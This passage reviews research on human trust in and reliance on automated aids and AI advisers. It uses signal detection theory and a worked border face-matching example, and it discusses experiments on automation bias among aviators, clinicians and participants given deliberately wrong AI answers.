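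This explanation for the weak link has the most direct support. It also suggests that the wrong people may be relying on the machine. Patton cites research showing that people often overrate their own abilities, especially at difficult tasks. He also cites a 1995 study by Riley that found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used automation. Training may also matter. In an experiment by Moray and colleagues, operators were more confident in themselves if they had done the task by hand before first using the automation.

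### Seventeen Army aviators

Workload can change reliance without changing trust. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems simultaneously in a simulator. The aviators could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes and filled in Jian and colleagues' trust checklist after each one.

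Neither the checklist nor a questionnaire about general trust in technology predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted the prompts. The job itself had far more effect on how they used the automation.

| Job | Trials in which the aviator switched on the automation unprompted |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 59 of 68 |
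| Tracking | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| Monitoring systems | 24 of 68 |

Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Their average workload rating was about 21 when they accepted and 16 when they did not. Their use of the automation did not clearly differ between 70 and 90 percent reliability.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a link between trust and reliance. In a sample that small, a correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues would almost certainly have missed one of 0.15. The aviators also gave one rating for the automation as a whole but made a separate decision for each job. Someone who trusted it with tracking but not with communications could not show this on the checklist.

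Other research on workload is mixed. Patton cites four studies in which people relied on automation more as their tasks became harder, and two that suggest the opposite. The three studies in Patton's review that varied workload and measured trust along with either reliance or gaze showed no consistent pattern. Workload probably explains why some people use a machine they doubt, but it can't fully explain the weak link between trust and reliance.

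### Could the link be stronger than it looks?

Researchers may also be measuring trust badly. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared Jian and colleagues' checklist with a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues based on Lee and See's theory. Scores on the two were only weakly related, so at least one must measure something other than what most people in the field call trust. Averaging results across studies that use different questionnaires therefore mixes measurements of different things.

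Even a questionnaire on the right subject contains random error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose people's trust scores correlate at 0.8 when they answer the same questionnaire twice, and their reliance correlates at 0.6 from one session to the next. The correlation we would expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.8 × 0.6),

so an observed 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.22. To make a true correlation of 0.5 look like 0.15, both measures would have to be so poor that they correlated with themselves at only 0.3.

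A narrow range of ratings has a similar effect. If everyone in a study uses the same fairly good machine for an hour, most of them may rate it 5 or 6 out of 7, which leaves few differences in trust that could predict reliance. Under the cost rule, such a group could show no correlation at all. If the threshold is 95 percent and every participant thinks the machine is between 70 and 90 percent reliable, they should all check every time. But a narrow range alone would reduce a correlation of 0.5 to 0.15 only if trust varied about a quarter as much within the study as it does in general. With the random error from the example above, halving the range of trust would be enough to reduce 0.5 to about 0.2. The true link could therefore be moderate, although nobody has shown that it is.

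Low stakes may also explain why people's attitudes don't always match their behaviour, since Chancey and Handley found that some opinions about a machine affected behaviour only under higher risk. If low stakes were the only reason, paying people for good decisions should bring attitude and behaviour together, but experiments with real money suggest that payment alone is not enough.

### Preferring a person and following an AI

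Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, ran two investment experiments at what is now City St George's, University of London, with 138 and 578 participants. In each round, a participant decided how much to invest, received advice from either an AI or a human, and then made a final decision. The game paid according to performance. Musso and Kappes measured reliance as the weight of advice:

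weight of advice = (final investment − first investment) / (advice − first investment).

Someone who starts at £40, receives advice to invest £80 and ends at £60 has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The average in the first study was 0.43. This measure is more informative than agreement, but it is undefined when the advice equals the first investment, and people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

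Participants' preferences averaged 57 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). Despite this slight preference for humans, they gave AI and human advice about the same weight in their decisions, although people with strong preferences did follow their preferred kind of adviser more. The conference abstract of the same work, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, concludes that preferring advice and using it are independent. That goes too far, because preference seems to have little effect only when it is mild.

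Preference is also different from trust. An investor who prefers to hear from a person may still think the AI just as competent. If she gives their advice equal weight, her behaviour is consistent with her attitude. Musso and Kappes found that people's intentions to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. This fits Lee and See's chain, which runs from attitude to intention to behaviour.

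In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another human, or received no advice, and then made a decision about real money. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. Since donations were similar even without advice, the result may reflect how hard it is to change people's giving more than their trust in AI. If advice raised some donations and lowered others, those effects would also cancel out in the average.

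In other settings, whether the adviser is a human or a machine does affect how much people rely on it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot changed their choices significantly more than human advisers did. It was no less influential when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in the result, although this gave them a reason to trust it less. In contrast, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong advantage for human advice when people had to decide whether to follow it. Musso and Kappes's finding of equal reliance may therefore be specific to their investment game.

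### Comparing people and comparing one person over time

All the correlations behind Patton's average compare different people. They show whether people with high trust rely on a machine more than people with low trust do, but not whether a person relies on it less after her own trust falls. A person's reliance could fall with her trust even if the correlation across people were zero. In the invented example below, three officers rate their trust from 1 to 7 before and after the agency improves its matcher.

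| Officer | Trust in old matcher | Old matches accepted unchecked | Trust in new matcher | New matches accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 3 | 70% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 5 | 80% |
| C | 6 | 60% | 7 | 70% |

With either matcher, the correlation across the three officers is zero, but each officer accepted more matches when her trust rose. Differences between the officers could hide this pattern. Officer A may never give high marks, or she may work at the busiest booth. Officer C may have a supervisor who insists on checks. Comparing each officer with herself holds these factors roughly constant.

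The claim that declining trust can increase bias is about change within a person, so the figure of 0.15 is not evidence against it. Some evidence suggests that trust and reliance are more closely linked when they change within a person. In Patton's third experiment, a change in the gap between trust and self-confidence was associated with a change in use. In experiments that varied reliability, average trust and average reliance usually rose and fell together, though some of these compared separate groups. Ranes and colleagues asked each aviator about trust four times, which could have tested the link well. But their model combined differences between aviators with changes in the same aviator into a single estimate of trust's effect, and they found no effect.

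Even if each person's reliance closely tracked their trust, that wouldn't show that trust causes reliance. An officer who sees a better matcher make fewer mistakes may rate her trust in it higher and also stop checking its results, without the higher trust being why she stopped. Patton cites three studies whose statistical analyses suggest that trust explains part of the effect of reliability on reliance, but these analyses have the same weakness as Chancey and Handley's.

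### What the weak link means for trust as risk-taking

Patton objects to the common practice of using reliance to measure trust, and this objection fits Lee and See's reasons for defining trust as an attitude. For those who follow Deutsch or Luhmann and look for trust in the choice itself, the same evidence counts against the questionnaires, because ratings do little to predict who will take the risk.

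Mayer and colleagues' theory is consistent with the low correlation between trust and reliance, since two people with equal trust may perceive quite different risks. But the theory would fit any correlation, which makes it hard to test properly. Researchers would have to measure perceived risk and self-confidence too, and check whether trust predicts reliance much better among people who are similar in both. Patton's experiments do part of this for self-confidence.

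Most of these studies also count how often people rely on a machine, which is a poor measure of how much risk they take. An officer who accepts a hundred matches where an error would be harmless relies on the matcher more often, but takes less risk, than a colleague who accepts one match where an error would be disastrous. An experimenter could instead gradually raise the penalty for a wrong acceptance and record the penalty at which each person starts to check. If a check costs 1 unit and always reveals the truth, someone who starts checking when the penalty reaches 50 is acting as if the machine were right 98 percent of the time. If she also states how often she thinks it is right, the two percentages can be compared directly, unlike a trust rating out of 7 and a count of accepted matches.

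## How does a change in trust shift the balance between two kinds of error?

An officer who compares every face with the passport herself can still be influenced by the matcher. She may ignore the screen when a face clearly fits the photograph, but she is unsure about many faces, and for those a "no match" may be enough to make her stop the traveller. Her trust affects how much the matcher's answer sways her. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, gives a way to calculate the errors she makes if the answer sways her too much or too little.

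### Telling faces apart and drawing the line

The theory treats the officer's impression of a traveller as a number, in this case how different the face looks from the photograph. Impostors look more different on average, but some resemble the photograph closely, and some genuine travellers have aged or lost weight. Because the two groups overlap, the officer will make mistakes wherever she sets the cutoff.

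Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Her response criterion, written c, is how much evidence she requires before she stops someone. Researchers calculate both from the share of impostors she stops (her hit rate) and the share of genuine travellers she stops (her false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

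The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An officer who stops 84 percent of impostors and 16 percent of genuine travellers has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who stops 69 percent of impostors and 7 percent of genuine travellers also has a d′ of 2, but her c is 0.5. She is just as good at telling impostors from genuine travellers, but she needs more evidence before she stops someone.

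Better light or training could raise an officer's sensitivity and reduce both kinds of error. Moving the criterion only trades one kind for the other. The best place for it depends on how common impostors are and what each error costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard rule, which in terms of costs is

β = (1 − P)/P × (cost of stopping a genuine traveller)/(cost of missing an impostor).

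P is the probability that the traveller is an impostor. The officer should stop him if an impostor is at least β times as likely as a genuine traveller to give her the impression she has. If her impressions of each group follow bell curves of equal width, the best criterion c is ln β / d′.

### What an alarm should do to the criterion

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed that a person with an aid uses two criteria, one after an alarm and one after silence. An alarm makes a target more likely, so the person should require less evidence of her own than she would without the aid. After silence, she should require more. How far she should move each criterion depends on how good the aid is, but she actually moves it according to how good she thinks the aid is.

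Suppose a border agency sends doubtful cases to a second desk, where 20 percent of travellers are impostors. A matcher there raises an alarm ("no match") for 90 percent of impostors and 10 percent of genuine travellers. Out of 1,000 travellers, 180 impostors and 80 genuine travellers set off the alarm, so the chance that an alarm is right is 180/260, or 0.69. The matcher raises no alarm for the other 20 impostors and 720 genuine travellers, so the chance that a traveller who doesn't set off the alarm is an impostor is 20/740, or 0.03.

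Three officers work at this desk, each with a d′ of 2, and both kinds of error are equally serious. The well-informed officer knows the matcher's true rates. The doubting officer thinks it catches only 70 percent of impostors and raises false alarms for 30 percent of genuine travellers, and the trusting officer thinks the rates are 98 and 2 percent. Each chooses the criteria that would be best if her beliefs were correct. The table shows the errors each would make, on average, with the same 1,000 travellers.

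| | Trusting officer | Well-informed officer | Doubting officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of an impostor after an alarm | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Believed chance of an impostor after silence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Criterion after an alarm | −1.25 | −0.41 | 0.27 |
| Criterion after silence | 2.64 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Follows a false alarm (stops a genuine traveller) | 48 | 22 | 8 |
| Follows a wrong silence (lets an impostor in) | 19 | 16 | 11 |
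| Rejects a right alarm (lets an impostor in) | 2 | 14 | 42 |
| Rejects a right silence (stops a genuine traveller) | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| All errors | 69 | 54 | 73 |

Without the matcher, an officer would use a criterion of 0.69 for everyone and make 112 errors. The matcher alone would make 100. So all three officers make fewer errors than they would by ignoring the matcher or copying it, even though two of them are badly wrong about how good it is.

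The well-informed officer follows wrong advice 38 times and rejects right advice 16 times. She is making the fewest errors possible with the evidence she has, though a researcher who only counted errors might call her over-reliant. Comparing the numbers of the two errors therefore doesn't show whether someone is biased.

The calculation assumes that the officer's and the matcher's errors are independent. If poor light or an old photograph causes both to make errors on the same travellers, an alarm gives the officer less new information, and she should move her criterion less.

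### Does a fall in trust increase bias?

We can use the second desk to test the claim by Lai and colleagues that declining trust can increase bias. Suppose the trusting officer learns the true rates from a report on the matcher's mistakes. She now follows wrong advice 38 times instead of 67 and rejects right advice 16 times instead of 2. Her trust has fallen, and she makes 15 fewer errors. If she then believes another report that puts the rates at 70 and 30 percent, she follows wrong advice only 19 times but rejects right advice 54 times, making 19 more errors than when she believed the true rates.

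Both falls in trust reduce one kind of error and increase the other, but only the second moves the officer away from the balance that the matcher's reliability justifies. The claim by Lai and colleagues is true if trust starts at or below the justified level, and false if trust starts above that level and does not fall below it. If trust falls from well above the level to well below it, the bias changes direction and may end up larger or smaller. If the trusting officer had gone straight to 70 and 30 percent, her total errors would have risen only from 69 to 73, and a supervisor who looked at totals would hardly have noticed that she had gone from trusting the matcher too much to trusting it too little.

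If "bias" means leniency instead, the same loss of trust in the matcher can make an officer more lenient or more suspicious, depending on the stakes. In the example, the doubting officer lets in 53 impostors, compared with 30 for the well-informed officer, and stops slightly fewer genuine travellers. But if missing an impostor were ten times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller, both officers would need much less evidence to stop someone. Each would then let in about 8 impostors, but the doubting officer would stop 157 genuine travellers, compared with 93 for the well-informed officer.

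The reason is that stakes and trust affect the criteria in different ways. Higher costs for a missed impostor lower both criteria by the same amount. Trust changes the gap between them, which for someone who follows the rule is

gap = (1/d′) × ln[H(1 − F) / ((1 − H)F)],

where H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate she attributes to the aid. Neither the costs nor the share of impostors appears in this formula. The gap is 2.2 for the well-informed officer, 0.8 for the doubting officer and 3.9 for the trusting one.

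Douer and Meyer treat the gap as a measure of trust that needs no questionnaire. It has an advantage over counting how often people agree with an aid, because raising the stakes should not change it. But it also depends on how well the officer thinks she can tell faces apart. If she underrates that ability, she will use a wide gap even with modest trust in the matcher. The gap therefore measures trust in the machine relative to trust in oneself, which Lee and Moray thought governs the use of automation.

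### Acting on alarms and resting on silence

An officer can lose trust in the matcher's alarms but still relax when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with alarms from reliance, in the narrow sense, on silence. His earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that the two might be separate dimensions of trust.

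Losing trust in the alarms makes the officer let in more impostors and stop fewer genuine travellers. Losing trust in the silences has the opposite effect. Suppose the well-informed officer, who lets in 30 impostors and stops 24 genuine travellers, comes to doubt only the alarms and treats them as the doubting officer does. She then lets in 58 impostors and stops 10 genuine travellers. If she instead doubts only the silences, she lets in 25 impostors and stops 34 genuine travellers.

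The matcher's own errors also affect the two responses differently. The next table shows what happens at the second desk if either the matcher's false alarms or its misses double.

| Matcher | Chance of an impostor after an alarm | Chance of an impostor after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 10% false alarms | 0.69 | 0.027 |
| False alarms double to 20% | 0.53 | 0.030 |
| Misses double to 20% | 0.67 | 0.053 |

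More false alarms make a system's alarms much less believable but hardly change the danger when it is silent, so a sensible person would comply less with its alarms. If the system instead misses more targets, the danger when it is silent nearly doubles while its alarms stay about as believable, so a sensible person would rely less on its silence.

Chancey and Handley found this pattern. False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses affected reliance but not compliance. Trust helped to explain the effect of false alarms on compliance, but their overall analysis favoured the conclusion that it played no part in the effect of misses on reliance. They therefore argue that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. They also propose that errors affect behaviour through trust only when the operator faces a noticeable choice and some risk. An alarm presents a choice,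 but people can easily let silence pass without deciding anything.

The table supports their conclusion for a different reason. A person can respond differently to alarms and silences without holding two separate attitudes, because someone with a single accurate picture of how often the matcher errs in each direction would also do so.

An aid's silence can deserve far more trust than its alarms. Douer and Meyer built an aid for 30 students who were looking for defective items in a simulated factory. They set it to avoid misses almost regardless of how many false alarms it raised. It caught 99.6 percent of defects but also raised an alarm for 65 percent of intact items. With 40 percent of items defective, an alarm was right only 51 percent of the time, while its silence was right 99 percent of the time.

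### How far people fall short with a good aid

Signal detection theory also provides an ideal for judging real people's decisions. Misplaced criteria lower the combined sensitivity of person and aid, which researchers calculate from all the final decisions. Every officer at the second desk has a d′ of 2 by eye. With the matcher's help, the well-informed officer's decisions have a d′ of 2.9, while the doubting officer's have a d′ of only 2.6.

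In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared more than 100 people with this ideal in three experiments. Participants decided whether pictures made of coloured dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. On average, only 52 percent of the dots were the dominant colour. Each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both ways. They knew that the aid was right 93 percent of the time, and they learned after each picture whether their own answer was right.

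Participants answered correctly about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid. They would have done better by always repeating the aid's answer. In the three experiments combined, the aid raised d′ by 0.54, less than half the increase of about 1.2 that ideal use of its yes-or-no answers would have produced.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, so participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. They gained no more than participants who saw only the aid's answer. In the third experiment, participants won or lost five points per picture. This made no clear difference either, but the points were not worth any money.

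Participants moved their criteria in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The average criterion was −0.54 after one answer from the aid and 0.60 after the other, while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. Judging by these averages, participants behaved as if the aid were right a little under 80 percent of the time. They had been told it was right 93 percent of the time, so they either did not believe the figure or did not fully act on it.

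Douer and Meyer found the largest shortfall where an aid could help most. Sixty students inspected rectangles representing factory products, and the defective ones were longer on average. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact product and lost two for accepting a defective one. The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped, so that half the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student worked with a weak aid and a good one. The last column below gives the accuracy at which the students' average gap would have been ideal.

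| Student's own d′ | Aid's actual accuracy | Best gap between criteria | Average gap | Accuracy implied by the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 87% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 2.3 | 69% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 69% |
| 2.3 | 87% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 78% |

Combined sensitivity was roughly 10 to 15 percent below the ideal in every group. Students with poor eyesight for the task and a good aid reached a d′ of 2.0, but the aid alone reached 2.3, so they too would have done better by copying it.

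Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated themselves. The numbers fit this explanation, since a gap of 2.0 would be ideal for someone who judged the aid correctly but believed that her own d′ was about 1.95 instead of 1. They fit equally well if the students judged themselves correctly but thought the aid was right only 73 percent of the time. Students could tell that the good aid was better than the weak one, and the less able group rated its own ability lower than the more able group did. But these ratings do not show which explanation is correct, because a rating from 1 to 7 does not translate into a d′.

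*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this pattern by varying task difficulty and the aid's reliability among 127 people. Participants always fell short of the ideal, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People seem to depend on an aid to a roughly moderate degree, and to increase that dependence too little when the aid gets better or their own task gets harder.

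*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports the experiment most relevant to border officers. People decided, with an aid's help, whether two pictures showed the same face, and their performance came closest to that of the least efficient strategies tested. Results with coloured dots and rectangles therefore seem to apply to faces too, at least in a laboratory.

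### Worthless aids and wrong cues

If people adjust too little, they should also use a bad aid too much. Meyer found this in his 2001 experiment, in which students did a detection task with a warning light. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment, so losing trust in an uninformative light could only have improved their decisions.

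A poor aid can make people look efficient. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved people's sensitivity, but people came closer to the ideal performance for their aid as the aid got worse. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) explains that the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people miss little benefit by using it poorly.

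Speed matters as well as accuracy, and an aid that takes time to read may slow people down. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, measured this in two experiments with 36 students each, who classified shapes as circles or ellipses with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, an aid that was right 50 percent of the time, or no aid. Their measure of efficiency compares how quickly correct answers accumulate with and without help:

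C(t) = ln F(t, unaided) / ln F(t, aided),

where F(t) is the proportion of responses made by time t. A value above 1 means that the aid made decisions more efficient. Right advice produced no overall gain. Wrong advice reduced efficiency on easy shapes in the first experiment, where students worked with one aid at a time, and on all shapes in the second, where the aids appeared in random order.

The comparison is with each student's own unaided performance, so the lack of a gain does not by itself show how far the students were from the statistical ideal. The one gain in accuracy came in the second experiment, where the better aid made students more accurate on the difficult shapes.

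In the first experiment, students were also clearly more accurate when the 82 percent aid was right than when it was wrong, but there was no clear difference with the 50 percent aid. The students apparently gave the better aid more weight, and this made them less accurate when it was wrong. The true effect may be larger, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took these low scores as a sign that the four were not engaged, but they may have been the students who relied on the aid most.

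### Distrust or sluggishness

People adjust their criteria too little even when no machine is involved, so the small shifts with good aids are not necessarily a sign of distrust in machines. When researchers change how common targets are or the penalty for an error, people move their criteria in the right direction but not far enough, a tendency known as "sluggish beta". Bartlett and McCarley consider their results consistent with it. An officer might believe that the matcher is right 93 percent of the time, say so on a questionnaire, and still move her criterion only half as far as that belief warrants. Raising her trust further would then correct her criterion only by making her believe the matcher is more accurate than it is.

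The participants may not have been moving a criterion at all. Bartlett and McCarley found that their data fitted another account about equally well, in which a person who disagrees with the aid gives in to it with some fixed probability, regardless of her confidence in her own answer. This would also make her appear to use a lower criterion after an alarm, as would any habit of siding with the aid. They prefer the sluggish criterion because the other account fits only if people's probabilities of giving in are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, which they find implausible.

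The two accounts predict different effects of lost trust on errors. If an officer has a movable criterion, then as she trusts the matcher less, she first overrules it where her own evidence is strongest and she is most likely to be right. If she instead gives in to the matcher at random, she overrules it just as readily on faces she can hardly judge, so the same drop in agreement would lead to fewer correct decisions. Bartlett and McCarley suggest telling the accounts apart by comparing how people use an aid when their own evidence is weak and when it is strong.

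On either account, people in these experiments gave accurate aids too little weight, so a further fall in trust would probably have increased their bias, as Lai and colleagues claim. When the warnings were uninformative, a fall in trust would have reduced the bias. But none of the experiments lowered a person's trust to see which errors changed, and most gave participants only one task and plenty of reason to look at every picture. An officer with a long queue may stop looking at faces and accept whatever the screen shows, so that her own d′ is close to zero. At the second desk, a fall in trust that made her look again could cut her errors from 100 to 73, even if she then trusted the matcher far less than it deserved.

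## When do people follow wrong advice, and when do they reject right advice?

The officer who accepts whatever the screen shows is displaying automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Researchers have found it in pilots, doctors, nurses and students. In other experiments, however, people rejected an algorithm that forecast better than they did. Whether lowering trust would help depends on which error people are making and whether trust is causing it.

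### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* defines a commission error as following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error as failing to act because the machine gave no alert. A border officer makes the first error by acting on a false alarm, and the second by failing to act because the machine missed something it should have flagged.

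In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out when a gauge needed a response, and the other half had only the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded only about six times in ten, while students without it responded to nearly all of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two times in three.

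Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published a year earlier. Every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, though in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not do so on such a warning alone. This mismatch is another reason to be careful with questionnaires about trust.

Complacency is a related problem. People who supervise a reliable machine notice fewer of its failures than people who do the same job by hand, mainly when they also have other tasks. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A busy officer may therefore miss the matcher's errors without having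 decided to trust it.

Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Under the cost rule, someone in charge of a very reliable machine should check it rarely, and will then miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less often than was worthwhile. The flight task comes close to meeting this test, since the students had accurate gauges in front of them and glancing at them took little time. But Skitka and colleagues inferred the bias from the students' behavior and did not vary how much the students trusted the aid.

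### AI answers that were wrong by design

Following an AI's advice is often sensible, which makes over-reliance hard to recognise. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, dealt with this by choosing questions that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know".

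Some participants had no AI, while others could ask one about each question. In Study 1a, they queried the model live. From Study 1b onwards, those with AI saw one of three wrong answers the researchers had saved for each question, and in Study 4 this answer appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

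| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
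| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, participants in the groups without AI answered 27.5 percent of questions correctly on average, but those in the groups with AI answered only 9.2 percent correctly. Some participants with AI must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Participants with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one that asked about confidence, their average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for participants without AI. With payment, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

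Payment reduced the damage but did not remove it. In Study 3, participants asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it was not. In Study 4, participants always saw the AI's answer, but payment still doubled their accuracy, so some of them must have overruled it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when an AI was available, but the effect of payment on these answers was small and about the same with or without AI.

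Under these payment rules, participants should expect to gain money by answering only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, paid participants without AI answered 27 percent of questions correctly and 32 percent wrongly, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over six questions. Paid participants with AI answered 16 percent correctly and 76 percent wrongly, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents.

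Marcoccia and colleagues argue that none of this can be sensible delegation because the advice was almost always wrong, but participants did not know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others. Someone used to such models might reasonably have expected the AI to be right more than half the time. Fok and Weld recommend grading reliance by strategy instead of outcome, and by that standard some of these participants did nothing wrong. The experiments are better evidence that people seldom notice an AI's errors than that they ignore signs of them. They also do not establish whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with an AI that is usually right.

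Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust. They suggest that participants may have trusted the AI, that having an answer available may have made it seem easier to commit to one, or that fluent wording may have suppressed the doubt that normally makes people pause. Saving effort could explain why people copied an answer instead of trying to remember the film, but it cannot easily explain the fall in "I don't know" responses, because leaving a question blank was easiest.

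Advice labelled as coming from an AI does not always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. Participants predicted how much money another player had given them. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below their own. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. The contrast with the film questions may be due to the different tasks, since these participants had already made a prediction that the advice contradicted, whereas many people facing the film questions had no answer of their own. The experiment had no group without advice, so part of the fall could come from being asked twice.

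### Clinicians given faulty advice

Professionals with training in AI also follow its mistakes. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points.

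Nobody in this trial worked without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, separated these effects in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. As *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes, the students answered 25 exam questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or no AI. Misleading explanations made students less accurate than having no AI, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

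*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The first ten suggestions were probably meant to raise trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment cannot show how much they affected the results.

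People follow wrong advice partly for reasons that have little to do with machines. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy whichever label it carried. An officer who accepts a false "match" from the software might also accept one from a colleague.

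People can also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents in breast imaging, who classified an image and then decided what to do for the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had classified the image correctly still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4 percent of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3 percent of evaluations. Recording only the residents' classifications would have missed much of the harm.

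Errors of omission occur with current systems too. In a randomised study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's predictions for either all cases or only some, with the rest deferred to them. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

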